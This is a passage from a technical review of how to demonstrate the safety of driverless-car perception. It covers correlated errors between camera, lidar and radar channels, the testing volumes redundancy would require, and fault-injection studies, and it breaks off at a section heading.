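Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much stricter target than RAND did, allowing at most one accident caused by a sensing error in 10⁹ hours of driving. Americans have about one fatal accident per million hours. Without further assumptions, testing a system against the stricter target would take more than 10⁹ hours, the amount 3.3 million cars drive in a year. They therefore propose three sensing channels, each built separately on a different technology, which vote on whether the situation is dangerous.

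The argument does not need full independence. Two channels are "one side *c*-approximate independent" if

P(both fail) ≤ *c* × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

Independent channels satisfy this condition with *c* = 1. With *c* = 10, channels may fail together up to ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The condition sets only an upper limit because rarer joint failures are not a safety problem.

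Suppose each channel misses a danger with probability at most *p* in an hour. A two-of-three vote misses it only if at least two channels do. Each of the three pairs of channels fails together with probability at most *cp*², so the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3*cp*². The same reasoning gives 3*cp*² for ghosts, so the probability of either kind of failure is at most 6*cp*².

With *c* = 1, this bound equals 10⁻⁹ when *p* is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 77,000 hours. By the 3/*p* rule, each channel must then run about 230,000 hours without a failure, compared with 3 billion for the whole system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give rounded figures of 10⁵ and 10⁹ hours.

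The required test grows with the square root of *c*, so channels that fail together 100 times as often as chance each need 2.3 million hours of testing. The value of *c* depends on the error correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for independent channels to 1 for channels that always fail together. If both channels fail with probability *p*, they fail together with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so *c* is roughly 1 + ρ/*p*. When failures are very rare, even a tiny correlation makes *c* very large. At *p* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, a correlation of 0.01 gives a *c* of nearly 800. To stay within the target at that correlation, each channel could fail only once in 60 million hours, and its test would take 180 million hours.

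Gottschalk and colleagues found the same pattern for frames. With two independent channels, either of which can detect the danger, the number of frames needed in the best case falls from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, which would cost about €40 million to label. With a correlation of 0.01 between the channels, the number is 37 billion. They consider a correlation that low rare in practice, and measured much higher ones between networks that classify simple images.

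A short test also can't prove that the correlation is low enough. Showing directly that two channels fail together less than once in 10⁹ hours takes 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing, which is the test that redundancy was meant to replace. Gottschalk and colleagues reach this conclusion with a formal confidence interval for the correlation. The case for independence therefore has to come from knowledge of how the sensors work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras, and that bad weather can confuse cameras but not radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in it, while a lidar may report objects that aren't there. Because these errors differ, they don't combine into a majority for either one.

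### What counts as failing together?

The bound multiplies probabilities per hour, so two channels count as failing together if both fail at any time in the same hour. Weast (2020), an Intel engineer and Mobileye vice president, uses the same method in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*. He multiplies the failure probabilities of two channels that each fail once in 10⁴ hours and gets a joint failure once in 10⁸ hours. That is the rate at which both fail within the same hour, although he describes it as two systems failing "at exactly the same time".

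If each failure lasts one second, joint failures are 1,800 times rarer than in Weast's calculation. A failure in the second channel overlaps one in the first only if the two begin within a second of each other, which leaves a window of two seconds. The chance of that is 2 seconds divided by 10⁴ hours, or about 1 in 18 million. The first channel fails once in 10⁴ hours, so an overlap occurs once in 180 billion hours.

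Failures that last longer than an hour make it more likely that both channels are blind at once. If mud or a loose connection blinds a channel for 24 hours of driving before anyone notices, the window for overlap is 48 hours, and both channels are blind together once in 2 million hours. This falls short of Weast's own goal of once in 10 million.

Missed objects are most naturally counted per encounter, rather than per hour or second, because both channels have to detect the same pedestrian in the same few seconds. If a car meets 100 objects an hour that it must react to, a channel that misses one object every 10⁴ hours misses one in a million.

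| Two independent channels, each failing once in 10⁴ hours | Joint failure once in |
|---|---|
| each failure blinds the channel for 24 hours | 2 million hours |
| both fail within the same hour | 100 million hours |
| both miss the same object | 10 billion hours |
| two one-second failures overlap | 180 billion hours |

In the three-channel design, one-second failures would cut the test from 230,000 hours per channel to about 5,500, and a channel that failed every 1,800 hours would be good enough. But short failures tend to come in clusters. If two channels have all their failures in the worst 1 percent of driving time, such as heavy rain at night, their failures overlap 100 times as often as they would if spread evenly, even if the exact seconds are random. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities per hour, rather than per second, leaves some room for such clusters. It is therefore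 more cautious for brief failures, but not for a sensor that stays blind all day.

The figure of 52 million frames also depends on Gottschalk and colleagues' choice to multiply failure probabilities per kilometre. Multiplying them per frame, with a frame every 10 metres, would have given 5 million.

### Mobileye's claim and the case for early fusion

Mobileye makes this argument for its True Redundancy design. Showing that a single fused system fails less than once in 10⁸ hours takes 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing without a failure, while showing that two independent channels each fail less than once in 10⁴ hours takes 3 × 10⁴. Mobileye's own figures, hundreds of millions of hours for a fused system and tens of thousands for separate channels, are consistent with this calculation.

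In its 2020 post *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy*, Mobileye put the figure for fused systems at only "millions" of hours. The post describes two separate test fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar, and compares the two subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. Mobileye also builds redundancy into each subsystem. For example, the cameras find vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation.

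These are a supplier's claims about its own product, and they give design reasons for independence but no measured rate of joint failures. In March 2026, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for cars that need no human to take over, according to Mobileye (2026). Such a system is a company's set of procedures for controlling risk, so the recommendation doesn't confirm any failure rate.

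Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, adds that a car with separate subsystems can keep driving if one of them fails, while a car with a fused system has to stop at once. But Weast estimates that human drivers have one injury accident in 50,000 hours. A subsystem that fails once in 10,000 hours fails five times as often as that, so the car should not keep driving for long.

Engineers who prefer early fusion accept longer testing because, as Gottschalk and colleagues point out, a network that fuses all sensors can only be tested directly. In return, they get a more accurate detector that can combine faint evidence from several sensors, and they don't have to assume that sensor errors are independent, which nobody can prove at such low error rates. A developer with separate channels also has to make each one good enough to drive alone, even though radar and lidar cannot see the colour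 of a traffic light.

Waymo (2026) says that its system, which combines cameras, lidar and radar, passes a formal safety review before it goes on public roads. The company can also point to its driverless record, which needs no assumption about how the sensors fail. At 25 miles per hour, its 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours. Even with no failures, that record could only show a rate below about 3 in 10 million hours. Direct evidence can settle whether a car injures fewer people than human drivers do, but not whether it meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

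### Simulation, replay and checks without labels

Simulation is most useful for finding out how dangerous an error is once it has happened. The 2026 junction study by Nascimento and colleagues needed only about 18,000 simulated runs to compare missed vehicles with ghosts, because the researchers inserted the errors instead of waiting for them to occur. The study therefore can't show how often a real detector makes such errors, which has to be measured from real sensor data.

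Using a simulator to replace billions of miles of driving is harder to defend. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving policy. The developers then change the policy, and once in 100 million hours the new one does something odd that confuses human drivers. The earlier comparison with reality doesn't show that the simulated drivers would be confused too. Simulated camera images also differ from real ones. In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues considered neural networks that make these images more realistic promising, but noted that simulated worlds still lacked variety.

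Replaying recordings avoids both problems for perception. Engineers run new software on old sensor data and compare its output with what was actually there. This works because what a car's sensors record depends little on how the new software would have driven, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to correct for the remaining effect by altering the recorded data. Replay doesn't work for planning, because the other drivers in a recording can't react to a different decision.

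Mobileye uses recordings from driver-assistance systems in customers' cars, which it says cover billions of miles. Nearly all of those cars have cameras but few have lidar, so the recordings are probably much more useful for the camera subsystem than for the other one.

Measuring the error rate still requires knowing what was really on the road, and labelling by hand is the main expense. A stronger network can produce the labels instead. It can run offline, without time pressure, and use later frames, in which a possible pedestrian is closer. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest checking a moderate sample by hand to see how well disagreements between this network and the one being tested match real errors.

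A car with two channels offers a similar shortcut, because at least one channel is wrong wherever they disagree. If each errs in 1 frame in 500 and the errors are independent, they disagree in about 1 frame in 250. By labeling only those frames, people would find all but 1 in 500 of each channel's errors. With an error correlation of 0.5, however, the channels would share about half of their errors, and the comparison would miss all of the shared ones. The second channel couldn't correct those errors either.

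Other checks that don't need labels, such as TRIM's warnings for lidar detectors, run inside the car. They can signal the car to slow down, but they don't count errors, so they can't replace a test.

### Why a software update reopens the question

The 3/*p* rule applies to a single system that doesn't change. Different software drove the miles recorded before an update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strict view that the count must restart from zero after even one line of the planning software changes, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure.

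Waymo's total mileage grew by roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, driving another 275 million miles would take about 16 months, during which the company could not fix any fault it discovered.

Developers can test each new version of the perception software on the same recordings, and with separate channels they need to retest only the one they changed. But once engineers have fixed the errors they found in those recordings, a clean result on a retest shows only that those errors are gone, not that the rest of the road is safe. Fresh recordings only partly solve this. If a team tests 20 versions that all just fail to meet the target, each on new data, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

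Discarding all the old evidence after an update is also too pessimistic, since most updates change little. Engineers can instead carry over their confidence at a reduced level. For example, the car that went 100 million miles without a death had a 96 percent chance of being the better one. If an update has a 10 percent chance of turning it into the worse one, that probability drops to 86 percent, and it takes another 74 million miles without a death to bring it back to 96 percent.

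Replay can justify a figure lower than 10 percent, but the 3/*p* rule also limits what replay can show. If the new version processes 30,000 hours of recordings without a new dangerous failure, engineers can rule out a fault that appears more often than once in 10,000 hours. A fault that appears once in a million hours would most likely go undetected until the car is on the road.

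## Do different sensors fail independently?

Different sensors fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, partly because an object that is far away or half hidden is hard for all of them to detect. Camera and lidar still differ enough to be worth combining, but a small overlap in their errors removes most of the gain that independent sensors would bring.

### How correlation limits a second channel

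Suppose two channels each err on a share *p* of all objects. Let *A* be 1 for an object on which the first channel errs and 0 otherwise, and define *B* in the same way for the second channel. The average of *A* × *B* is then the share of objects on which both err. The error correlation ρ is the covariance of *A* and *B* divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is P(both err) − *p*², and each standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

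ρ = (P(both err) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Solving for the joint error rate gives

P(both err) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two sensors each make an error on a fraction *p* of objects, chance alone makes both err on *p*² of them, and any positive correlation adds to that. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation can account for most of the joint errors. At *p* = 0.002, chance produces 4 joint errors per million objects, and a correlation of only 0.01 adds about 20 more.

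| Error correlation ρ | Both of two channels err | Compared with one channel | A two-of-three vote errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 250,000 | 500 times rarer | 1 in 83,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 42,000 | 83 times rarer | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 10 times rarer | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 1,250 | 2.5 times rarer | 1 in 670 |
| 1 | 1 in 500 | no rarer | 1 in 500 |

The last column also assumes a beta-binomial model, because the correlation between pairs of channels doesn't determine how often all three err at once. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) applies this model to car sensors. In the model, difficulty varies between situations, and the sensors err independently at a given difficulty. At a correlation of 0.4, a vote among three channels is wrong almost as often as a single channel.

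Dividing the joint error rate by *p* gives the chance that one channel errs when the other does, which is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). For small *p* this is nearly equal to ρ, as Berk and colleagues point out. If a lidar misses 40 percent of the objects that the camera misses, and both rarely err, ρ is about 0.4. For a given ρ, a second channel can therefore reduce the error rate by at most a factor of 1/ρ, however accurate both channels become.

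Two sensors' misses can be correlated even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose 1 percent of objects are hard to detect, and each sensor misses 10 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. Each sensor's overall miss rate is then about 0.2 percent, and for any given object the two sensors' misses are independent. Yet both sensors miss the same object once in 9,900 objects, 25 times as often as the square of the overall miss rate implies, because their misses cluster on the hard objects. The correlation is about 0.05.

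Berk and colleagues give an extreme example of three identical sensors that each err once in 10 million hours. If their errors were independent in every 0.05-second measurement cycle, a vote among them would fail about 4 times in 10¹⁹ hours. A correlation of 0.00001 makes that rate seven million times higher, but the vote still fails only about 3 times in 10¹² hours. That is far more reliable than any car needs, so the size of the increase alone doesn't show whether a correlation is harmful.

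Correlated errors increase the amount of testing needed. To show that a sensor vote errs at most once in 10 million hours, each sensor would need 40 hours of error-free testing if the errors were independent, up to 5,900 hours at correlations up to 0.0001, and 19 million hours if the sensors always failed together. The 40-hour figure also depends on multiplying the sensors' error probabilities for each cycle, which makes simultaneous independent failures look extremely unlikely.

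### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between small neural networks trained in pairs to classify either handwritten letters or small colour photographs in ten classes. They varied whether both networks in a pair learned from the same images or from separate halves, whether they had the same number of layers, and whether they began from the same kind of random settings. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

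| Training images | Correlation, letters | Accuracy, letters | Correlation, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Changing the layers or the starting settings moved the correlation by no more than 0.01. Training the networks on separate images lowered it noticeably, which supports BMW's choice to train its three safety channels on separate datasets, but the correlation was still far from zero. On the letter images, two networks that each err 10 percent of the time would both be wrong on about 1 percent of images if their errors were independent, but on about 6 percent at a correlation of 0.58. The networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, which may explain part of the drop in correlation.

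Gottschalk and colleagues count two networks as failing together whenever both are wrong, even if they misread the same letter as two different letters. A car could notice that kind of disagreement. But two wrong answers about whether a pedestrian is there are always the same, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

The correlation between the two networks' errors was highest where the networks were most certain. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. For letters in the four most certain groups, the correlation was at least 0.96, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. Mislabelled images may be part of the reason, because both networks then count as wrong for giving the right answer. In the least certain group, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.28 for networks trained on separate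 images. For a car, a confident error in both channels is the worst case, because the car can't detect it from low confidence or disagreement.

They then tried to train the networks to make independent errors. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the training penalised the other for assigning a high probability to that same answer. A heavy penalty brought the correlation on the letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from more than 91 percent to about 72 percent. With a mild penalty, the correlation fell to about 0.5, each network lost little accuracy, and the pair's combined accuracy was almost one percentage point higher than the 93.5 percent achieved with ordinary training.

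Adding more networks helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. With five ordinarily trained networks, the average correlation was 0.67, and all five were wrong on about 4 percent of the letters. Five independent networks with the same 9 percent error rate would all be wrong on about 6 letters in a million. At least three of the five trained networks were right on 92 percent of letters, compared with 91 percent for one network and more than 99 percent for five with independent errors.

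### Five views of the same object

Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated a car with several sensors. They took three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, rotated each to five fixed angles and turned each view into a flat image. Each of five networks saw only one angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25, less than half the correlation between networks that saw identical letters.

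The lower correlation made combining the networks far more useful. Each network alone recognised between 70 and 82 percent of the digits, but adding up the probabilities from all five gave 89 percent. For the letters, combining them raised accuracy only from 91 to 92 percent. All five networks were still wrong at once on about 3 percent of the digits, compared with the roughly 0.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. Training for independence lowered the correlation further, to 0.15 under the heaviest penalty, but it made the individual networks much less accurate and did not improve the combined answer.

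These experiments show that building networks separately isn't enough to make their errors independent, but they can't show how strongly the errors of a real camera and a real lidar are correlated. Five views of a digit all come from the same kind of measurement, whereas a lidar supplies its own light and measures distance, so real sensors might share fewer errors. They might also share more, because the digit images don't include heavy rain or objects hidden behind a van, which can affect both sensors. The networks also erred on between 8 and 34 percent of images, far above the example detector's 0.2 percent, and the correlation among common errors may differ from that among rare ones. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the correlations they measured would reduce the amount of test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

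### How much data it takes to prove a low correlation

Suppose two channels each err on 0.2 percent of objects, and engineers want to show that the correlation between their errors, ρ, is below 0.002. At that level, correlation adds as many joint errors as chance alone would produce. Even if a sample of *N* objects shows zero correlation, the true value could be as high as about 1.64/√*N* at 95 percent confidence, so engineers would need about 680,000 objects to reduce that margin to 0.002. They would need 750,000 to show directly that both channels err together on fewer than 1 in 250,000 objects.

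Gottschalk and colleagues show that this match is general, since both numbers are inversely proportional to the tolerable joint error rate. In a sample of 680,000 objects, each channel errs about 1,360 times, but independent channels err together only about three times, and those few cases provide nearly all the evidence about joint errors.

Showing that a second channel is useful takes much less data. If the correlation ρ were 0.1 or more, the channels would err together on at least 1 in 4,900 objects. About 15,000 objects without a joint error are therefore enough to rule out a correlation that high, provided the 0.2 percent error rate for each channel is right. Higher correlations take even less data to detect. Among 10,000 objects, channels with a correlation of 0.4 err together about eight times, while independent channels almost never would. The objects have to come from separate situations.

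Even with a third channel, small correlations greatly increase the amount of labelled data needed. In the best case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider for fatal errors, three independent channels would need 1.5 million labelled frames, but three channels with correlations of 0.01 would need about 5 billion.

### What camera and lidar miss together

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 annotated objects. A detection counted if its confidence was at least 0.3 and its box, seen from above, overlapped the true box by more than 0.3.

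Both detectors found 37.8 percent of the objects. The camera alone found 8.6 percent, the lidar alone found 22.4 percent, and neither found the remaining 31.2 percent. In total, the camera therefore missed 53.6 percent and the lidar 39.8 percent. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed 0.536 × 0.398 = 21.3 percent together. For channels with different miss rates, the joint rate is

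*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

and the observed 31.2 percent gives a ρ of about 0.40. This figure and the last two columns below are calculations from the percentages in the published table, not results that Cao and colleagues report.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
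| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Distance explains part of the correlation, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors. Calculating from the table, we find that about 8 percent of the objects were within 10 metres, 42 percent between 10 and 30, 29 percent between 30 and 50, and 21 percent further away. If the misses had been independent within each distance band, both detectors would have missed about 23.6 percent of all objects. Distance, split this coarsely, therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between 21.3 and 31.2 percent.

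Hidden objects probably explain some of the rest. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) tested three camera and three lidar detectors on nuScenes pedestrians, and all six did worse the more of a pedestrian was hidden. However, distance hurt the camera detectors more than the lidar detectors, while the lidar detectors more often missed people who were standing, sitting or lying than people who were walking. The camera can therefore often make up for the lidar when a pedestrian is standing still nearby.

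The camera made up for the lidar's misses mainly at short range. Within 10 metres, it found two-thirds of the objects that the lidar missed, but beyond 50 metres it found only 6 percent. It was most useful for small objects. The share of objects that only the camera found was 16.8 percent for traffic cones and 13.7 percent for pedestrians, but only 5.3 percent for cars and 2.9 percent for trucks. Cao and colleagues saw the same difference between pedestrians and cars in the KITTI and Waymo data, which come from cars with different sensors.

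How much the sensors backed each other up also varied with direction. The lidar detected 7 percentage points more of the objects than the camera did in front of the car, and 20 points more behind it. Cao and colleagues suggest that the rear camera's wider lens causes this difference. A single correlation for the whole car therefore doesn't show where one sensor makes up for the other's misses.

### Do the figures apply to a car on the road?

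The miss rates are much too high to describe a working driverless car, partly because Cao and colleagues define a miss strictly. If a pedestrian's box is 70 centimetres square, a detection 40 centimetres to one side counts as a miss. In their results, the lidar detector TransFusion-L found 49 percent of pedestrians. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that the same model detected 85 percent when they accepted any position within 2 metres and a confidence as low as 0.14. Many of the joint misses may therefore be objects that both detectors detected but placed badly or scored low.

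The detectors are also research models. Cao and colleagues scored each frame separately, so the results don't show whether both sensors missed the same object for long enough to endanger anyone. The results cover only missed objects, so they don't show how often both sensors detect the same nonexistent object. Cao and colleagues also didn't analyse weather or lighting, which can affect both sensors at once. The two detectors were probably trained on the same labelled scenes, and sharing training data raised the correlation in the image experiments.

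Better detectors would have fewer misses in common. When Cao and colleagues replaced the camera detector with an older, weaker one and left the lidar detector unchanged, the share of pedestrians that both sensors missed rose from 37.1 to 44.4 percent. The share that the camera found and the lidar missed fell from 13.7 to 6.4 percent. This comparison doesn't show whether the correlation would stay the same if the detectors missed only 1 object in 500.

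The estimate of joint failures depends heavily on which measure of dependence stays constant as miss rates fall. Within 10 metres, the two detectors missed the same object 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, and the correlation between their misses (ρ) was 0.16. For two channels that each miss 0.2 percent of objects, both would miss one object in 3,100 if ρ stayed at 0.16, but one in 140,000 if the ratio stayed at 1.8. The data fit both assumptions equally well. The estimate of one in 3,100 is closer to the truth if the remaining misses are mostly of objects that are hard for every sensor, and the estimate of one in 140,000 is closer if each sensor has its own rare weaknesses.

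As distance increases, the correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.51 while the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.2. The ratio falls because detectors that already miss most objects can't miss the same ones much more often than chance. Comparing correlations between systems with very different miss rates can therefore be misleading.

### Does radar add independence?

Cao and colleagues did not test radar and name it as a later extension of their data. Radar's resistance to fog is a good reason to add it, but doesn't show how often radar and the other sensors would fail together. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) still listed the dependence between the errors of different sensor technologies as something researchers had not fully quantified. Their German paper, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, is about proving that automated vehicles' perception is safe.

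Radar's independence is also useful only if radar can do the same task as the other sensors. If a camera identifies an object while a radar only measures its distance, neither can replace the other. In their 2017 paper, Berk and colleagues call such sensors complementary rather than redundant and leave them out of their calculation. Suppose a radar channel can detect pedestrians by itself, and it and a camera channel each miss 1 in 500. For both to miss a pedestrian ten times less often than either does individually, the correlation between their errors must be no more than about 0.1. Physical differences between the sensors make that plausible, but an attack on the car or a software fault could still affect both.

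### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Engineers can use how often several sensors agree to estimate the sensors' error rates without labeled data. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on lane-keeping systems, traces the idea to medicine, where Hui and Walter used it in 1980 to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without a perfect test for comparison.

If objects are equally common throughout the data, the method needs at least three channels. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each say whether a patch of road holds an object. If errors are rare and independent, two channels disagree almost exactly when one of them errs, so their rate of disagreement is close to the sum of their error rates. Three pairs of channels give three equations, and the camera's error rate is

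*e*(camera) = (*d*(camera, lidar) + *d*(camera, radar) − *d*(lidar, radar)) / 2,

where *d* is the share of patches on which a pair disagrees. If camera and lidar disagree on 3 percent of patches, camera and radar on 6 percent, and lidar and radar on 7 percent, then the camera errs on 1 percent, the lidar on 2 percent and the radar on 5 percent. Nobody has to label a single frame.

Shared errors distort the result, because two channels that make the same mistake agree. Suppose camera, lidar and radar each err on 0.2 percent of patches, the errors of camera and lidar have a correlation of 0.4, and the radar's errors are independent of both. Camera and lidar then disagree on 0.24 percent of patches, compared with 0.4 percent if their errors were independent. The equations give an error rate of 0.12 percent for each of them and 0.28 percent for the radar. The radar looks more than twice as unreliable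 as the others, although it is equally accurate and is the only channel that would catch their shared mistakes. Multiplying the two estimates of 0.12 percent would suggest that camera and lidar err together on about 1 patch in 700,000, when they really do so on about 1 in 1,250.

A model can include the dependence between sensors, but it needs more than three sensors if objects are equally common throughout the data. Three sensors that each answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of answers, which gives seven independent frequencies. There are already seven unknowns without any correlation: a miss rate and a ghost rate for each sensor, and the share of patches that hold an object. That leaves no frequencies to estimate a correlation. Five sensors give 31 frequencies for 11 such unknowns.

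*Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that estimates both the sensors' reliability and the dependence between their errors without reference truth. On synthetic data it found the correct reliabilities, provided the statistical model suited the errors. The paper suggests that the data could be collected from ordinary cars with human drivers and standard sensors. The main difficulty it identifies is checking that the model is right without reference truth. An object that every sensor misses leaves the same record as an empty road, so the number of such objects the method infers depends entirely on the model.

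Tests on real data have given mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) applied the method to an area that five sensors could all see and compared the estimates with high-resolution lidar data and human labels. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, converted object lists from Waymo's public driving data into maps that mark each area as occupied or empty. Some settings gave close estimates, but the results were not robust to changes in the settings. Engineers would therefore need some labelled data to choose the settings, and more for any conditions in which the sensors share errors differently.

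## Which failures does a second sensor not catch?

A second sensor helps when the first one fails alone and the software acts on the second one's data. It does not help when a single event disables both, when someone deliberately deceives both, or when both work but the software misjudges what they detected. This last failure played a large part in the Tempe crash and in several of Waymo's recalls.

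### A miss rate that more sensors can't lower

A common cause is one event or flaw that makes several channels fail at once. Suppose each channel misses a share *p* = 1/500 of objects through its own independent errors, a common cause blinds every channel in a share *c* = 1/100,000 of encounters, and the car reacts if any channel reports an object. With *k* channels, the car then overlooks a share of about *c* + *p*ᵏ of all objects.

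| Channels | Objects overlooked, independent errors only | Objects overlooked, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 498 |
| 2 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The common cause hardly matters for a car with one channel, but it accounts for most of the misses with two. A fourth channel would waste money. Engineers can then reduce misses further only by finding the common cause and reducing *c*.

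### Calibration, timing and combined faults

In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They point out that fusion software often assumes that sensors degrade independently. That assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera and the radar still measures distances, but they expect it to fail for calibration, software and combined faults.

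Calibration here means the settings that tell the software where each sensor sits and which way it points, not the reliability of confidence scores. Vibration, ageing, a knock or a repair can make these settings wrong. An error of two degrees in a lidar's direction is enough to make a pedestrian in the lane 50 metres ahead appear to be on the pavement. The lidar still delivers clean data, so checking it alone finds nothing. If a camera puts her in the right place, the software can detect the disagreement but can't tell from it which sensor has moved. Slow drift is especially hard to notice because the car keeps working while the sensors gradually stop matching.

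Software faults inside a sensor can delay its data or repeat old data. Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit of 94 routines that add faults to recorded data, including delays of up to 0.8 seconds for camera and lidar frames and up to 2 seconds for radar frames. At the speed of the Tempe car, a 0.8-second delay makes a stationary object appear 16 metres further away than it is. A frozen camera can be worse, because it may keep sending its last good image, so the network gives its usual high confidence. If two sensors share the clock that stamps their frames or the computer that passes them on, a fault there can make both late together, and they will still agree with each other.

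Combined faults are harder to recognise than single ones. A small crack in a lens lets in moisture, and the crack and condensation together scatter light in ways that neither would alone. A lidar whose scanner wobbles can lose shifting patches of the scene in fog. These symptoms look like ordinary clutter, so a detector built for single faults may miss them. Combined faults also span two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers equipment that malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the conditions, such as a lidar in fog, so a cracked lens that mists up falls under both.

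Each kind of fault needs its own check. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors with one another to find calibration faults, monitoring each sensor's health to find hardware and weather problems, and checking timestamps and frame order to find late or repeated data. They derived the combined faults by pairing single faults rather than from incidents, and they haven't matched the toolkit's severity levels to real damaged sensors. The taxonomy is a good list of faults to test for, but it doesn't show how often each one occurs.

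### Injecting faults into a complete driving system

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how such faults affect driving. They simulated 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults in Baidu's Apollo software, which combines data from the two sensors, and ran each fault in 100 traffic scenarios. They counted violations such as collisions, blocking other road users, running red lights and failing to reach the destination, but only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault. For each scenario, a search algorithm varied the fault's settings, such as the angle of raindrop streaks on the lens, to find the most harmful ones.

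| Fault | Camera: scenarios with violations | Lidar: scenarios with violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Strong light | 28 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Dirt or weather on the surface | 10 (rain), 23 (snow) | 86 (rain, snow or mud) |
| Damage or wear | 34 (broken lens) | 61 (lost laser beams) |

The lidar compensated almost perfectly for a misaligned camera, but the camera could not compensate for a misaligned lidar. Apollo takes the positions of obstacles mainly from the lidar points, so a tilted lidar puts them in the wrong place, and a working camera doesn't correct the error. The fused detectors that found almost nothing without lidar depended on it in the same way, so a second kind of sensor doesn't always provide a backup for the first.

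The lidar couldn't help with traffic lights either, so the car has no second sensor for this task. When a fault gave the camera image a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on.

Strong light was the clearest common cause, since it overexposes the camera and swamps the lidar's receiver. Tian and colleagues found markedly more violations when they injected both faults together. They then tried to reproduce some of the failures on a real car with a 32-beam lidar and one camera, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They selected five sets of ten simulated failures for each of five faults. Shining a powerful torch at both sensors reproduced 92 percent of the failures on average. Tilting or shifting the lidar reproduced about 80 percent, and covering or dirtying the camera lens reproduced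 about 60 percent.

These figures come from a search for harmful settings, so they don't measure how often violations would occur in traffic. Tian and colleagues found fewer violations when they chose settings at random. Rain on both sensors caused violations in 39 scenarios, compared with 86 for a dirty lidar alone, which suggests that the severity of the simulated fault matters as much as its type. Tian and colleagues interpreted the lower counts for ageing lidars as a sign of tolerance, although lost beams still caused violations in more than half of the scenarios. They didn't simulate any radar faults. Radar doesn't depend on light, so a radar channel that could detect obstacles by itself might have covered the cases in which light disabled the other two sensors.

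### Recorded data can hide the dangerous faults

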